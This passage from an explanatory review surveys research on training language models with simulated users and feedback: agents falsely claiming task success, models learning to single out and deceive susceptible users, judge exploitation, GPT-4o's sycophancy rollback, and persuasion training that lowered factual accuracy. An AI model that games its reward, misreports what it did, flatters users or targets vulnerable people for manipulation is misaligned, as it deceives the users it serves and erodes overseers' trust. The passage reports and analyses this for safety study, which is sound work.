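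That last fault is especially risky in training, because an agent could earn its reward by claiming success without doing the job. The paper's tests caught all ten faults, but they were designed with those faults in mind. In a comparison of six simulators on 351 real sessions, no simulator was best at all three tasks: ranking agents, matching users' overall behaviour and staying true to individual users.

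### Singling out susceptible users

Training with a realistic and varied set of simulated users can still teach a model to manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and travel booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. For instance, some told users that a booking had gone through when it had failed.

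The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible. The models learned to recognize and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. Plenty of variety among the other 98% did not prevent the manipulation.

A model that can tell users apart can gain from a trick that works on only a few of them. Adding more users who resist the trick shrinks the average gain but never makes it negative. Adding them may slow learning, since the model meets fewer susceptible users, but it also gives the model more practice at telling users apart.

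A KL penalty doesn't solve this either. The best policy weighs reward against the penalty separately for each conversation, so if manipulating one susceptible user is worthwhile, so is manipulating every similar user, however rare they are. Tests that average over ordinary users are also likely to miss the manipulation.

The experiment used only simulated users, so the particular tricks might not work on people. The simulated users must also have given some clue that they were susceptible, and susceptible people may be harder to identify. But the targeting the models learned can work with other tricks, because it requires only that some users reward bad behaviour and that the model can identify them.

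Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training and using another language model to filter out harmful replies. Both methods helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation. Another approach is to have judges, rather than the user, assign the reward. Suh and colleagues used judges who were told what the user wanted and scored whether the assistant had provided it, so pleasing the user was not enough by itself. But nobody tested those assistants for manipulation, and a model can learn to exploit a judge too. Zhou and colleagues found such exploitation when they trained the *ODYSSIM* simulators, and they reduced it by adding detectors.

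A related problem reached real users in an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) names a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely cause. This supports the concern about training on user feedback, but it doesn't replicate the experiment, because the flattery was widespread enough for many users to notice, while targeted manipulation would be much harder to spot.

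### Training for persuasion

The largest test with people concerns political persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people discuss political issues with 19 language models and measured how much the participants' opinions changed. For some models, the researchers chose among possible replies using a reward model trained to predict which reply would persuade a person most. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

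Training models for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than tailoring messages to the individual. The most persuasive models filled their replies with facts and evidence, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also made the models' claims less accurate.

This doesn't show that the false claims persuaded people. A model that makes more claims may simply make more mistakes, and Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that manipulative techniques did not consistently predict success. But a reward for changing people's minds penalizes false claims only if people notice them and become harder to persuade. In these conversations, that evidently didn't happen often enough to keep the models accurate.
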